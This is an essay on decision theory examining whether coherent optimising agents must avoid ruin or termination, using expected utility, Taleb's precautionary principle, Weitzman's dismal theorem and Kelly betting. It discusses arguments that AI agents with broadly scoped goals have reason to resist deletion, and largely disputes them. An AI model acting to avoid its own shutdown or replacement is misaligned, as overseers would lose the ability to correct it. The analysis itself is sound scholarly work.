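# Must Coherent Optimising Agents Avoid Ruin and Termination?

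## What it means to say that a coherent agent must avoid ruin

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure of the results of its choices. Writers on risk and writers on artificial intelligence often claim that a rational optimiser, whatever it values, must avoid losses it cannot recover from and must avoid shutdown. This report uses "ruin-aversion principle" as a label for the various versions of this claim. No theorem has that name, and the versions differ enough that one can be false while another is true.

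Suppose a firm earns 10 a year and expects to do so forever. Its owner, who cares somewhat less about later years than earlier ones, values that future at 100. A customer offers a contract that pays an extra 10 immediately but carries some chance of bankrupting the firm permanently, after which it would earn nothing. Most people would want to know how big that chance is before deciding whether to sign. Someone who holds the strongest form of the principle that a coherent agent must avoid ruin would refuse however small the chance. Both may think rationality requires their answer, so it helps to start with what decision theorists mean by "rationality".

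### What coherence requires

The usual standard comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 set out conditions on an agent's preferences over gambles. A gamble is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the conditions as four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
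- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between a worse outcome A and a better outcome C, then there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

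A coherent agent is one whose preferences satisfy all four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that these are exactly the agents that act as if maximising expected utility. For each such agent, some utility function assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher probability-weighted average of those numbers.

An agent's utilities are derived from its preferences. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Both sets of numbers describe the traveller equally well, so utility has no natural zero or unit.

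Philosophers still argue about the axioms, especially continuity, independence and completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists the main challenges as infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

The best-known defence of the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a job candidate in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the candidate holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. Gustafsson requires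 that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, since a rational agent could also lose to a better-informed trader. He then builds versions that work even against an agent that looks ahead.

This shows that coherent agents avoid one way of losing what they have, but it does not prove that they avoid ruin in general. Gustafsson extends the scheme until an agent with circular preferences pays more than $1,000,000 for something it could have kept for free. The dollars stand for anything the agent cares about, and the payment counts as a loss only because the agent itself ranks the end point below the starting point. The owner who signs the risky contract is in a different position, because he has accepted a chance of ruin in return for a chance of something he wants and has not paid to get back what he already had.

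None of the four axioms mentions survival, wealth or any other particular good. They constrain how an agent's preferences fit together but leave open what the preferences are for. Those preferences need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of someone who would rather sacrifice his own life than let his child die.

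Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that any behaviour maximises expected utility if the agent assigns positive utility to doing exactly that and zero to everything else. An owner who signs every ruinous contract can therefore count as a maximiser, as can one who signs none. Bales concludes that the theory predicts nothing unless we restrict the utility functions an agent may have, and that this restriction needs its own defence.

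Gustafsson partly answers this sort of trick with a rule that two outcomes count as different only if rationality permits an agent to care about the difference. The rule blocks the more far-fetched redescriptions, but it does not help the ruin-aversion principle. To use it, a defender of the principle would first have to show that rationality forbids an agent to be indifferent to its own ruin, which is the point in dispute.

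### States with no way out

The owner faces one decision, but most arguments about ruin concern a sequential decision problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, from start to termination.

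To compare trajectories, we add up the value they produce at different times, usually after multiplying it by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for each period of delay. The firm's value of 100 came from a discount factor of 0.9, which makes earnings of 10 a year starting now worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

An absorbing state is one that an agent never leaves once it has entered. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) models the death of an artificial agent as an absorbing state in which its sensors, policy and means of acting no longer function, and whatever it "does" leads back to the same state. Death is absorbing relative to the agent's own model of the world, which contains no continuation, even though engineers might one day repair the machine.

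They also contrast it with ordinary reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward, where a terminal state merely ends an episode and resets the environment. Such a state can mark success as easily as failure, as checkmate does in chess.

A state is absorbing if the agent can never leave it, however good or bad the state is. Bankruptcy that pays 0 a year for ever is absorbing and is worth 0. Retirement that pays 12 a year for ever is also absorbing, but at the same discount factor it is worth 120, more than the firm.

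### Resources, operation and goal

The textbook example of ruin is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the game. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use this example in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* to illustrate their definition of a ruin problem, in which a risk has a non-zero probability of causing unrecoverable losses. The example is slightly misleading because the gambler simultaneously loses his resources, his ability to keep playing, and his chance of winning money, which was his goal. In other cases, one of these losses can occur without the others.

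A foundation set up to eradicate a disease may spend its last dollar on the final round of vaccinations. It has then lost its resources for good but nothing else, since the foundation still exists and the disease is gone.

Suppose a program manages a city's water supply. Its operators build a better program for the same purpose, give it control of every pump and sensor, and delete the old one. The old program no longer operates, but it had lost no equipment before the handover, and its replacement pursues the same goal more effectively.

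A goal can also fail while the agent pursuing it survives. If the last specimen of a rare orchid dies, the trust founded to save it has failed in its goal, even if it still has its funds and staff.

Ruin means a loss of resources or options from which the agent cannot recover. Taleb and colleagues point out that a gambler who can earn a new stake still has some hope of reversing his misfortune. Termination means the end of the agent's own operation, whether or not its goals continue to be served. Both are distinct from defeat of the goal, which is what lowers utility for an agent that cares only about its goal. Ruin and termination are bad for such an agent to the extent that they bring defeat, as they very often do. An argument from the gambler's ruin to a program that resists deletion must therefore also show that deletion would defeat the program's goal, as the water program illustrates.

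### Four versions of the principle

The claims that travel under the heading of ruin aversion are of at least four kinds, and different evidence would overturn each.

| Version | Content | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict claim | No gain justifies any positive probability of ruin | One coherent agent that does better, by its own preferences, to accept a small chance of ruin |
| Long-run claim | A rational agent never follows a policy that makes eventual ruin certain | One problem in which a coherent agent's best policy ends in ruin with probability 1, though a safer policy was open to it |
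| Majority claim | Most possible goals give an agent a reason to avoid termination | A defensible way of counting goals on which most give no such reason |
| All-else-equal claim | Every agent with a goal has at least some reason to avoid termination, though other reasons may outweigh it | One goal that termination serves at least as well as continued operation |

Taleb and colleagues are the natural source for the strict claim. They hold that the harm from irreversible, total destruction is effectively infinite, so no finite gain can outweigh even a tiny probability of it. But they are writing about public policy on risks to whole societies or to life on Earth, and they concede that an individual's decision to "bet the farm" is generally a matter of his own preferences. Applying the strict claim to every coherent agent therefore goes well beyond their argument.

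They also argue that a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin looks reasonable on its own, but an agent that keeps taking it will eventually be ruined. If the risks are independent, the chance of ruin is about 63% after ten thousand exposures and above 99.99% after a hundred thousand. They infer that one must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

The arithmetic is right for a policy that goes on taking the same risk for ever. It does not touch an agent that takes the risk once and then stops. That agent breaks the strict claim and is perfectly consistent with the long-run claim. (In the other direction the inference is safer: an agent that refuses every chance of ruin can never be on a course towards certain ruin, as long as it always has a riskless option.)

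The other two claims concern goals and termination. Bales gives the example of a utility function that assigns 1 to every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. An agent with that goal can plausibly win more games if it stays in operation and gathers resources. Bales describes this as an argument one might make about "broadly-scoped" goals, which range over long times and large spaces and are hard to satisfy, and he credits the underlying idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The majority claim further requires that most possible goals be of this kind, or that narrower goals have the same effect. It also requires a definition of "most" that works when there are infinitely many possible goals.

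Christov-Moore and colleagues come close to the all-else-equal claim, at least for agents with bodies. They argue that the conditions of physical life "necessitate a homeostatic drive to maintain oneself", where homeostasis is the active upkeep of an agent's working condition. This may be sound as a recipe for building robots that last, but it needs another premise to apply to every agent with a goal. An environment may contain states that an agent cannot escape, but the agent has a reason to avoid them only if its values give it one. To supply that reason, they rely on a fundamental drive to persist, which they trace to Spinoza.

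### The break-even probability of ruin

The owner's problem has an exact answer once the values are in place. Let *V* be the utility of refusing the gamble, *V* + *G* the utility of accepting it and escaping ruin, *R* the utility of ruin, and *p* the probability of ruin. Accepting has expected utility

(1 − *p*)(*V* + *G*) + *pR*.

The gamble is worth taking when this exceeds *V*. Subtracting *V* from both sides leaves *G* − *p*(*V* + *G* − *R*) > 0, and therefore, as long as ruin is worse than success,

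*p* < *G* / (*V* + *G* − *R*).

If the owner values each unit of discounted earnings equally, then *V* = 100, *G* = 10 and *R* = 0, and the threshold is 10/110, or about 9.1%. He should sign if the chance of bankruptcy is 5% and refuse if it is 15%. *V* has to be the value of the firm's whole future under the best plan available, including any later gambles, or the threshold will be wrong.

Economists have used the same condition for some time. Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, ask how much extra wealth would persuade a person to accept a given probability of losing everything, and their equation is the one above with *R* set to zero. They interpret the zero point as bankruptcy or, in another application, as death for a person who does not want to leave anything to heirs. Setting it to zero loses no generality, since utility has no natural zero. They also assume, in a footnote,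 that the utility of ruin is finite, which is a more substantial assumption.

The threshold is the same whatever scale is used for utility, as it should be. Doubling every utility in the owner's problem and adding 50 makes refusal worth 250, success 270 and ruin 50, and the threshold is 20/220, still 9.1%. It depends only on the size of the drop from *V* to *R* compared with the gain *G*. In terms of odds, the owner should sign only when *p*/(1 − *p*), the ratio of the chance of ruin to the chance of escape, is below *G*/(*V* − *R*), here 1 to 10.

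That drop can be almost any size. If the owner could sell the bankrupt firm's buildings and live nearly as well, so that *R* = 90, the threshold rises to 50%. If he cares only that the town has a good bakery, and an equally good one would open the day after his closed, then *R* = 100 and he should sign at any probability of ruin short of certainty. If he has pledged his house and his family's savings, so that *R* = −900, the threshold falls to just under 1%. It is also about 1% for a more patient owner with *R* = 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, because the firm's future is then worth 1,000.

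Three of the four claims can be restated as claims about *R*. The strict claim requires a threshold of zero, which no finite *R* gives while there is anything to gain. For the two claims about termination, *R* is the value the agent's own preferences assign to a world in which it has stopped operating. The all-else-equal claim requires *R* to be lower than *V* for every goal when nothing else is at stake, and the majority claim requires this for most goals. The long-run claim also depends on *R*, but it depends as well on which gambles keep coming and what the agent can do between them. In all of these cases, the axioms do not determine *R*, which depends on what the agent wants and what happens to that after the loss.

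## Whether a coherent agent must refuse every chance of ruin

Unless ruin is infinitely bad, an agent with something to gain breaks even at some probability of ruin above zero. Anyone who claims that a coherent agent must refuse every chance of ruin therefore has to argue either that ruin is infinitely bad or that agents should not weigh it against gains at all.

### The argument from permanence

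Taleb and colleagues argue that ruin is infinitely bad, in five steps:

1. The harm of an event is the level of destruction added up over all the time the destruction lasts.
2. Ruin lasts for ever.
3. So the harm of ruin is infinite.
4. Every gain is finite.
5. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no gain can balance any chance of ruin.

A loss that lasts for ever need not be infinite for an agent that discounts the future. Bankruptcy costs the firm's owner 10 a year for ever, which he values at 100. Even at a discount factor of 0.999, the loss would come to only 10,000. The axioms allow an agent to discount, so an argument that works only without discounting cannot cover every coherent agent, even if many philosophers are right that a society should not discount the welfare of later generations.

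Giving up discounting also undermines the premise that gains are finite. A vaccine that wipes out a disease saves lives in every later year. If we add up harms over all future time, we should add up benefits the same way, which makes the vaccine's benefit infinite too. If developing the vaccine carries some chance of ruin, the sum becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

If the vaccine's benefits are finite because humanity will not last for ever, then the harm of ruin is finite too. Suppose causes beyond anyone's control bring a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year. Extinction today would then destroy, in expectation, 10,000 years of whatever makes the future valuable.

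Taleb and colleagues reason in much the same way about individuals when critics object that their principle would forbid anyone from ever crossing a road. They answer that pedestrians look before they cross, that one person's accident does not spread to everybody else, and that a human life is limited in length anyway. They reasonably defend a principle about risks to whole societies, but they also concede that a mortal agent's own death is not an infinite harm, so the argument from permanence gives such an agent no reason to refuse every chance of death.

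### What infinite harm does to preferences

Suppose an agent treats its own ruin as infinitely bad, and must choose between keeping what it has and taking a gamble between ruin and some gain. It prefers the gamble if the chance of ruin is zero, and prefers to keep what it has if there is any chance of ruin, however small. No probability of ruin makes it indifferent, but the continuity axiom requires one that does. So an agent with something to gain can refuse every chance of ruin only by violating one of the four axioms of coherence. A defender of the strict claim may answer that continuity, which is disputed, is a bad axiom, but that is a different thesis, and the theory of coherent agents doesn't support it.

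Infinite harm also makes it hard to choose between dangerous options. Bartha and DesRoches discuss this problem for conservation in *The Relatively Infinite Value of the Environment*. Saving a large region of habitat is better than saving a small one, but if both have infinite value, decision theory prescribes indifference. The same problem arises when options differ in their probability of harm. If death is infinitely bad, a patient choosing between an operation with a 1% risk of death and one with a 60% risk faces an infinite expected loss either way, and so has no reason to prefer the safer operation.

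This matters more because agents almost never have a riskless option. Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, argues in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that if ruin is a special case, then either we should drop everything to prevent a catastrophic asteroid strike, or we have no way of making decisions in a world where one could happen. Ford also doubts that ruin is a distinct class of problem. A gambler with an edge but limited cash may lose it all early and have to stop for the night. That is an absorbing state, yet it would be odd if the gambler needed a different theory of choice from someone who could keep playing on credit.

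Taleb and colleagues try to avoid having to refuse every chance of ruin by treating some risks as having practically zero probability. They argue that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so people need not worry that an ordinary one will destroy it. This advice is sensible but doesn't fit their argument, because infinite harm times a probability of one in a billion billion is still infinite. They even hold that a probability we expect to be zero yields infinities if we are at all uncertain about it. An agent that may ignore chances below some level will accept small chances of ruin for ordinary gains, which the strict claim forbids.

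### Putting survival first

A lexical rule avoids the arithmetic of infinity by having the agent pick the option that does best on one utility function and consult a second only to break ties. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, examines a version that Bartha, DesRoches and Daniel Steel defend. Its first function assigns −1 to a catastrophe and 0 to anything else, so the expected value is minus the probability of catastrophe. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits.

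This restores the ranking, and the patient can now choose the safer operation. The rule satisfies every axiom of expected utility except continuity. *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha 2023) extends the rule to dividing a budget among several possible catastrophes. As Stefánsson explains, the agent then minimises the expected number of catastrophes or, if the first catastrophe would make everything after it irrelevant, the probability that one occurs.

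But the rule requires the owner to make any sacrifice for even the smallest reduction in risk. If the firm faced a 5% risk of bankruptcy that he could not eliminate, and a consultant offered to reduce it to 4.9999% in return for nearly all the firm's profits for ever, he would have to accept. Real options hardly ever carry exactly the same probability of ruin, so ordinary benefits would hardly ever affect his decisions.

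Stefánsson's own objection concerns the line between catastrophe and lesser harm. Suppose a government decides that *x* patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe and *x* − 1 would not. Its advisers agree that avoiding a lockdown would put at most *x* − 1 patients there, and that the economic gain is worth it. Then the least trustworthy expert arrives late and says the number will be *x*. There is some chance that he is right, so if the government must refuse every chance of catastrophe, no economic gain can now justify staying open. The possibility of one more patient has reversed the decision, although one patient more or less is a trivial change from a social point of view.

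The government could make the line vague instead, but Stefánsson argues that this leads to cycles of preference or to situations in which no option is permissible. A cycle might arise in a series of policies, each with one more patient and a little more income than the last. If no single patient turns a tolerable outcome into a catastrophe, the government prefers each policy to the one before. But the last policy is plainly catastrophic and the first plainly isn't, so the government also prefers the first to the last, which gives it the kind of circular preferences that money pumps exploit.

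Some harms, such as human extinction, may have a sharp enough boundary to escape this objection. Stefánsson also grants that people who use the lexical rule may do better in practice than people who try to calculate expected utilities from very poor information. I think that is a good reason to use the rule as a rule of thumb in some emergencies.

 It does not show that rationality requires the rule of every agent.

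### Taking small risks again and again

Taleb and colleagues' argument from repeated exposure does not require ruin to be infinitely bad. A 1% risk of ruin taken 500 times leaves a survival chance of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Someone who would hate those odds should not judge each risk as if it were the only one.

An agent that takes the 1% risk only ten times has about a 90% chance of surviving, and it may have good reason to refuse the other 490.

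An agent that keeps taking risks forever may still survive if the risks shrink fast enough. Suppose the risks are independent and equal 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of surviving the first is 3/4, the first two 2/3, and the first three 5/8. The chance of surviving all the risks up to 1/*N*² is (*N* + 1)/(2*N*), which approaches 1/2 as *N* grows, so the agent has an even chance of surviving the whole infinite series.

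Even if the risks of ruin shrink towards zero, the agent's chance of surviving for ever can be zero. With independent risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving every risk up to and including 1/*N* is 1/*N*, which falls to zero as *N* grows. In general, if the risks are independent and each is below 1, the agent has a positive chance of surviving for ever exactly when the sum of the risks is finite.

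Risks often do shrink, because an agent that does well moves further away from ruin. Snow (1985), in *Risk and Uncertainty (Utility, Decision)*, gives the standard result for a gambler who stakes one unit at a time at even money and leaves all winnings in play. Ruin is certain if the bets are fair or unfavourable. But if the chance *p* of winning each bet is above one half, the probability of ever going broke from a starting capital of *w* is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*w*. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, a gambler who starts with 10 units and plays for ever has about a 1.7% chance of losing everything, and one who starts with 20 units has about a 0.03% chance. An agent can therefore go on taking risks of ruin without end and not be certain to be ruined.

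### Capping the probability of ruin

Some investors limit the probability of ruin without considering how bad ruin would be for them. The best-known rule of this kind is the safety-first principle, which the economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952. *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes it as minimising the probability of disaster while staying within the investor's budget and keeping expected final wealth at or above the disaster level.

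Snow points out that an agent that minimises the probability of ruin will take a tiny sure gain over any gamble that could lose money, however large the possible winnings and however unlikely the loss. Such an agent can still be coherent, because it maximises expected utility if survival has utility 1 and ruin has utility 0. It obeys the strict claim because it values only survival, so it gains nothing in return for risking ruin, and *G* in the break-even formula is zero.

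Most investors want to make money as well as avoid ruin, so the economist Lester Telser suggested that they maximise expected wealth among the options whose probability of ruin stays below a fixed cap. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) notes that this rule violates continuity and independence, since no increase in expected wealth can make up for even the slightest breach of the cap.

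An example shows how a cap on the chance of ruin can conflict with independence. An investor with 100 has a cap of 5%. She can take a sure gain of 10, or a gamble with a 92% chance of winning 100 and an 8% chance of losing everything. The gamble exceeds the cap, so she takes the 10. Now suppose she must choose before a coin toss, and on tails she gets neither option and keeps her 100. The gamble's overall chance of ruin drops to 4%, which is within the cap, and its expected gain is 42, against 5 for the alternative. She switches to the gamble. This violates independence, because the coin toss mixes the same chance of the same outcome into both options.

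Arzac then uses a result from Harry Markowitz. An investor who accepts the axioms and looks only at expected wealth and the probability of ruin must rank options by expected wealth minus a constant times the probability of ruin. If the constant is 1,000, the investor accepts an extra percentage point of ruin risk whenever it adds more than 10 to expected wealth.

A cap can also lead an investor to choose a portfolio that no such price would justify. In one of Arzac's examples, under any cap of at least 55% but below 75%, the investor chooses a portfolio with a 55% chance of ruin and an expected wealth of 0.97. Two other portfolios are available, one with a 35% chance of ruin and an expected wealth of 0.89, the other with a 75% chance and 1.12. Tossing a coin between these two would give the same 55% chance of ruin but a higher expected wealth, about 1.005. So whatever price the investor puts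 on ruin, at least one of the two is better than the portfolio chosen under the cap.

Snow found a way to begin with a cap and arrive at expected utility. Consider a gamble that changes the agent's capital by *a* with probability *p* and by *b* with probability *q*. Suppose the agent starts with capital *w* and will tolerate a probability of at most *R*^*w* of ever going broke, where *R* is between 0 and 1. Snow shows that it can repeat the gamble for ever within this limit if

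*pR*^*a* + *qR*^*b* ≤ 1.

If we define a utility function *U*(*x*) = −*R*^*x*, where *x* is the change in capital, the condition is equivalent to requiring the gamble's expected utility to be at least *U*(0), the utility of declining it. Snow has therefore derived a utility function from a limit on ruin, without starting from how much the agent enjoys money. An agent with 10 units that tolerates a 1.7% chance of ever going broke will accept one-unit bets at even money if it wins at least 60% of the time, and will otherwise refuse. The method also works for a sequence of different independent gambles, as long as each one meets the condition.

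Snow's test avoids the investor's reversal because it averages over outcomes. If a gamble fails the test, mixing it with a chance of no change leaves the average above 1, so the mixture also fails. But the test does not fully agree with expected utility. If stakes grow and shrink with the agent's wealth, the same method yields a power function of wealth. If the agent then ranks acceptable gambles by the most it would pay for each, the ranking violates independence. Snow considers that ranking reasonable and concludes that rationality does not require independence. Either way, an agent with a cap above zero accepts some chance of ruin.

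### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman came close to the strict claim while working within expected utility theory. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much consumption a society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the distant future. He assumes a power utility function, under which the value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

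If future growth follows a bell curve of known width, the expected value of an extra unit is finite. But nobody knows the width, and people have to estimate it from limited data. Allowing for this uncertainty gives the curve a fat tail, which means that the probability of extreme outcomes falls off relatively slowly. As disasters get worse, their probability shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra unit grows. The expected value of that unit is therefore infinite, and it remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

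To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, at which he assumes people die. He ties this minimum to a number based on the value of a statistical life, which measures how much extra consumption people require to accept a small risk of death. If the number is 100, a person would need about 1% more consumption to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. According to the dismal theorem, as this number grows without limit, so does the amount of consumption that society should give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future.

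Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the result depends on strong assumptions about both utility and probability. In his simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, and utility is proportional to −*c*^(1 − α), where a higher α means greater aversion to risk. Expected utility is finite only if *k* + 2 − α is above zero. It is finite with α = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5, but minus infinity with α = 3.5 and *k* = 1, so fat tails alone are not enough to make it infinite. Nordhaus also examined historical collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not appear fat enough for the theorem to apply.

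Nordhaus's objection to the utility function bears more directly on the strict claim. Suppose that for $10 trillion we could deflect an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero. Under Weitzman's original function, we should pay no matter how small the probability of a strike, even 10^-1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. He adds that the theorem doesn't include policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they may not affect which policy is best, however much they lower the value of every policy.

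Weitzman had anticipated part of this reply. He writes that the infinity is easy to remove, but that an arbitrarily large number takes its place, and its size depends on a floor or cut-off that nobody really understands. In *Fat-tailed uncertainty in the economics of catastrophic climate change*, Weitzman (2011) maintains that other mathematical structures would have led to similar conclusions. His argument still holds as a warning about cost-benefit analysis despite Nordhaus's criticism, because an analyst who ignores the tail may leave out most of what matters.

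The strict claim still fails, because the floor gives ruin a finite utility and the break-even formula applies again. Suppose the agent has Weitzman's own utility function, with his suggested degree of risk aversion, and the parameter based on the value of a life is 100. If death has utility 0, present consumption has utility 100 and twice that consumption has utility 100.5. The agent should then accept a chance to double its consumption if the risk of death is below 0.5/100.5, or about 0.5%. If the parameter is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.05%. The threshold falls to zero only if the parameter is infinite.

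## How the shape of the utility function decides which gambles are taken

The break-even formula uses the utilities of what the agent has, what it could win, and what ruin would leave. When the outcomes are sums of money, one curve of utility against money gives all three. Economists mostly use a handful of such curves, which imply very different attitudes to losing everything.

An agent has $100 and no other assets or income, so losing the $100 is ruin. A coin lands heads 60% of the time. In an all-or-nothing offer, the agent must either bet the whole $100 on heads or decline. With a free choice of stake, it can bet any part of its wealth at even money. The table gives the results for seven utility functions, where *w* is wealth in dollars.

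| Utility function | Formula | Utility at zero wealth | Payout on heads that makes it risk everything | Stake on one even-money toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *w* | 0 | Above $167 | $100 |
| Logarithmic | ln *w* | −∞ | None | $20 |
| Power, *g* = 0.5 | 2√*w* | 0 | Above $278 | $38 |
| Power, *g* = 2 | −1/*w* | −∞ | None | $10 |
| Exponential | −e^(−*w*/100) | −1 | None | $20 |
| Bounded | *w*/(*w* + 100) | 0 | Above $500 | $20 |
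| Threshold | 1 if *w* ≥ 200, otherwise 0 | 0 | $200 or more | $100 |

The logarithmic, exponential and bounded agents all stake about $20, so an observer could not tell them apart from this bet alone. But if heads paid $600 and tails lost them everything, the bounded agent would accept the bet and the other two would refuse.

### Linear utility

A linear agent values every dollar equally. Double-or-nothing on the coin has an expected value of $120, so the agent accepts. If it can choose its stake, each dollar it bets adds 20 cents to its expected wealth, so it bets everything it has.

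An agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything in every round, even when the game has many rounds. Ferguson shows why in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* by working backwards from the last round, where staking everything multiplies the agent's expected wealth by 1.2. Each dollar it carries into that round is therefore worth $1.20, however many dollars it has. So in the round before, it again maximises expected wealth by staking everything, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

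After 20 rounds the agent's expected wealth is 1.2²⁰, about 38 times what it started with. Its chance of having any money is 0.6²⁰, about 0.004% or one in 27,000, and in that case it has roughly $105 million. Ferguson works through a similar game with a two-thirds chance of winning and calls the strategy "silly", since the player could have grown rich with near certainty by betting less. Most people would agree, but only because their utility is not linear in money. A small charity that can always buy one more mosquito net at the same price might value money almost linearly.

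The online essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* considers an agent whose utility doubles with each extra unit of resources. With 100 units, it would accept double-or-nothing at any chance of winning above about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. One commenter points out that such agents would nearly always destroy themselves, so others would rarely meet a powerful one. That is a reason to expect few of them, but it does not make them incoherent.

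### Logarithmic utility and the Kelly rule

For an agent with logarithmic utility, the value of a gain or loss depends on the percentage change in wealth. Going from $100 to $200 is worth as much to it as going from $200 to $400, and halving its wealth lowers its utility by as much as doubling it would raise it. Since wealth can halve any number of times before it reaches zero, utility falls without limit, and no payout can make up for a chance of losing everything.

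The size of the stake it chooses goes back to Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, who imagined a gambler receiving unreliable tips over a private wire. Suppose the gambler stakes a share *f* of his wealth on every bet, wins with probability *p* and loses with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. After *W* wins and *L* losses, his wealth has grown by a factor of

(1 + *f*)^*W* (1 − *f*)^*L*.

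In a long game the shares of wins and losses approach *p* and *q*, so the logarithm of wealth grows on average, per bet, by

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p*/(1 + *f*) = *q*/(1 − *f*), so *f* = *p* − *q*, which is the Kelly rule. For the 60% coin, *f* is 20%, and wealth then typically grows by about 2% a toss. The mathematician Thorp heard of the rule from Claude Shannon and used it at blackjack.

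The growth rate that Kelly maximised is also the expected gain in logarithmic utility from a single bet, so a logarithmic agent follows his rule even if it will bet only once. Ferguson proves that the number of remaining rounds makes no difference to the best stake, because the logarithm turns the product of each round's growth factor into a sum, and the current stake affects only one term.

Kelly wrote that his rule follows from the way gains multiply in repeated bets, and he did not think the gambler needed logarithmic utility. He granted, though, that in a game of fixed length the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or rich. According to *A resource theory of gambling* (2025), the economist Paul Samuelson objected less to Kelly's mathematics than to the idea that all investors should follow the rule. Proponents of "ergodicity economics" have since revived that idea,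 which the next section examines.

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) tried the 60% coin on 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals. Each had $25 and half an hour to bet, with winnings capped at $250. Although they knew the odds, 28% finished with less than $2, and 18 of the 61 bet everything on a single flip.

Staking everything in such a game is not necessarily a mistake. A logarithmic agent with $25 in the game and $100 in the bank would stake 20% of its $125 on a single flip, which is the whole $25. Going bust in the game ruins an agent only if it has no money elsewhere. But 41 of the players bet on tails at least once, and no utility function that favours more money justifies that, since the same bet on heads was always better. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people's errors than about their utility functions.

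### Power utility

Power utility has the formula

*U*(*w*) = *w*^(1 − *g*)/(1 − *g*),

where *g* is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Linear utility is the case *g* = 0, and logarithmic utility fills the gap at *g* = 1, where the formula would divide by zero. An extra dollar adds *w*^(−*g*) to utility, so a higher *g* means that dollars lose their value faster as wealth grows.

To find the stake, we choose *f* to maximise *pU*(1 + *f*) + *qU*(1 − *f*), with current wealth as the unit. At the best stake, betting slightly more adds as much expected utility when the agent wins as it takes away when the agent loses:

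*p*(1 + *f*)^(−*g*) = *q*(1 − *f*)^(−*g*).

Rearranging gives

(1 + *f*)/(1 − *f*) = (*p*/*q*)^(1/*g*).

For the 60% coin, *p*/*q* is 1.5. If *g* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5² = 2.25, and *f* is 1.25/3.25, or about 38%. If *g* = 1, *f* is 20%, as Kelly found. If *g* = 2, the right-hand side is √1.5, or about 1.22, and *f* is about 10%.

Doubling *g* does not always halve the stake, though the last figure might suggest that it does. With a 90% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 80% of wealth, while an agent with *g* = 2 stakes 50%. Whelan (2026), in *The Kelly Criterion*, calls a version of the halving rule an "urban legend" among gamblers. In many repeated games, the agent can choose its stake one bet at a time. Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *A General Investment Model*, give conditions under which this is optimal for logarithmic, power and exponential utility.

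For any *g* above zero, an agent that can choose how much to stake never stakes everything, because the value of one more dollar grows without limit as wealth approaches zero. At *g* = 0.2, for example, it stakes about 77% of its wealth.

All-or-nothing offers do not let it hold anything back. If *g* is below 1, utility at zero wealth is zero, so ruin has a finite cost even though the last dollar is extremely valuable. The agent accepts a chance *p* of multiplying its wealth by *m*, and otherwise losing everything, if *p* × *m*^(1 − *g*) is above 1, or

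*m* > (1/*p*)^(1/(1 − *g*)).

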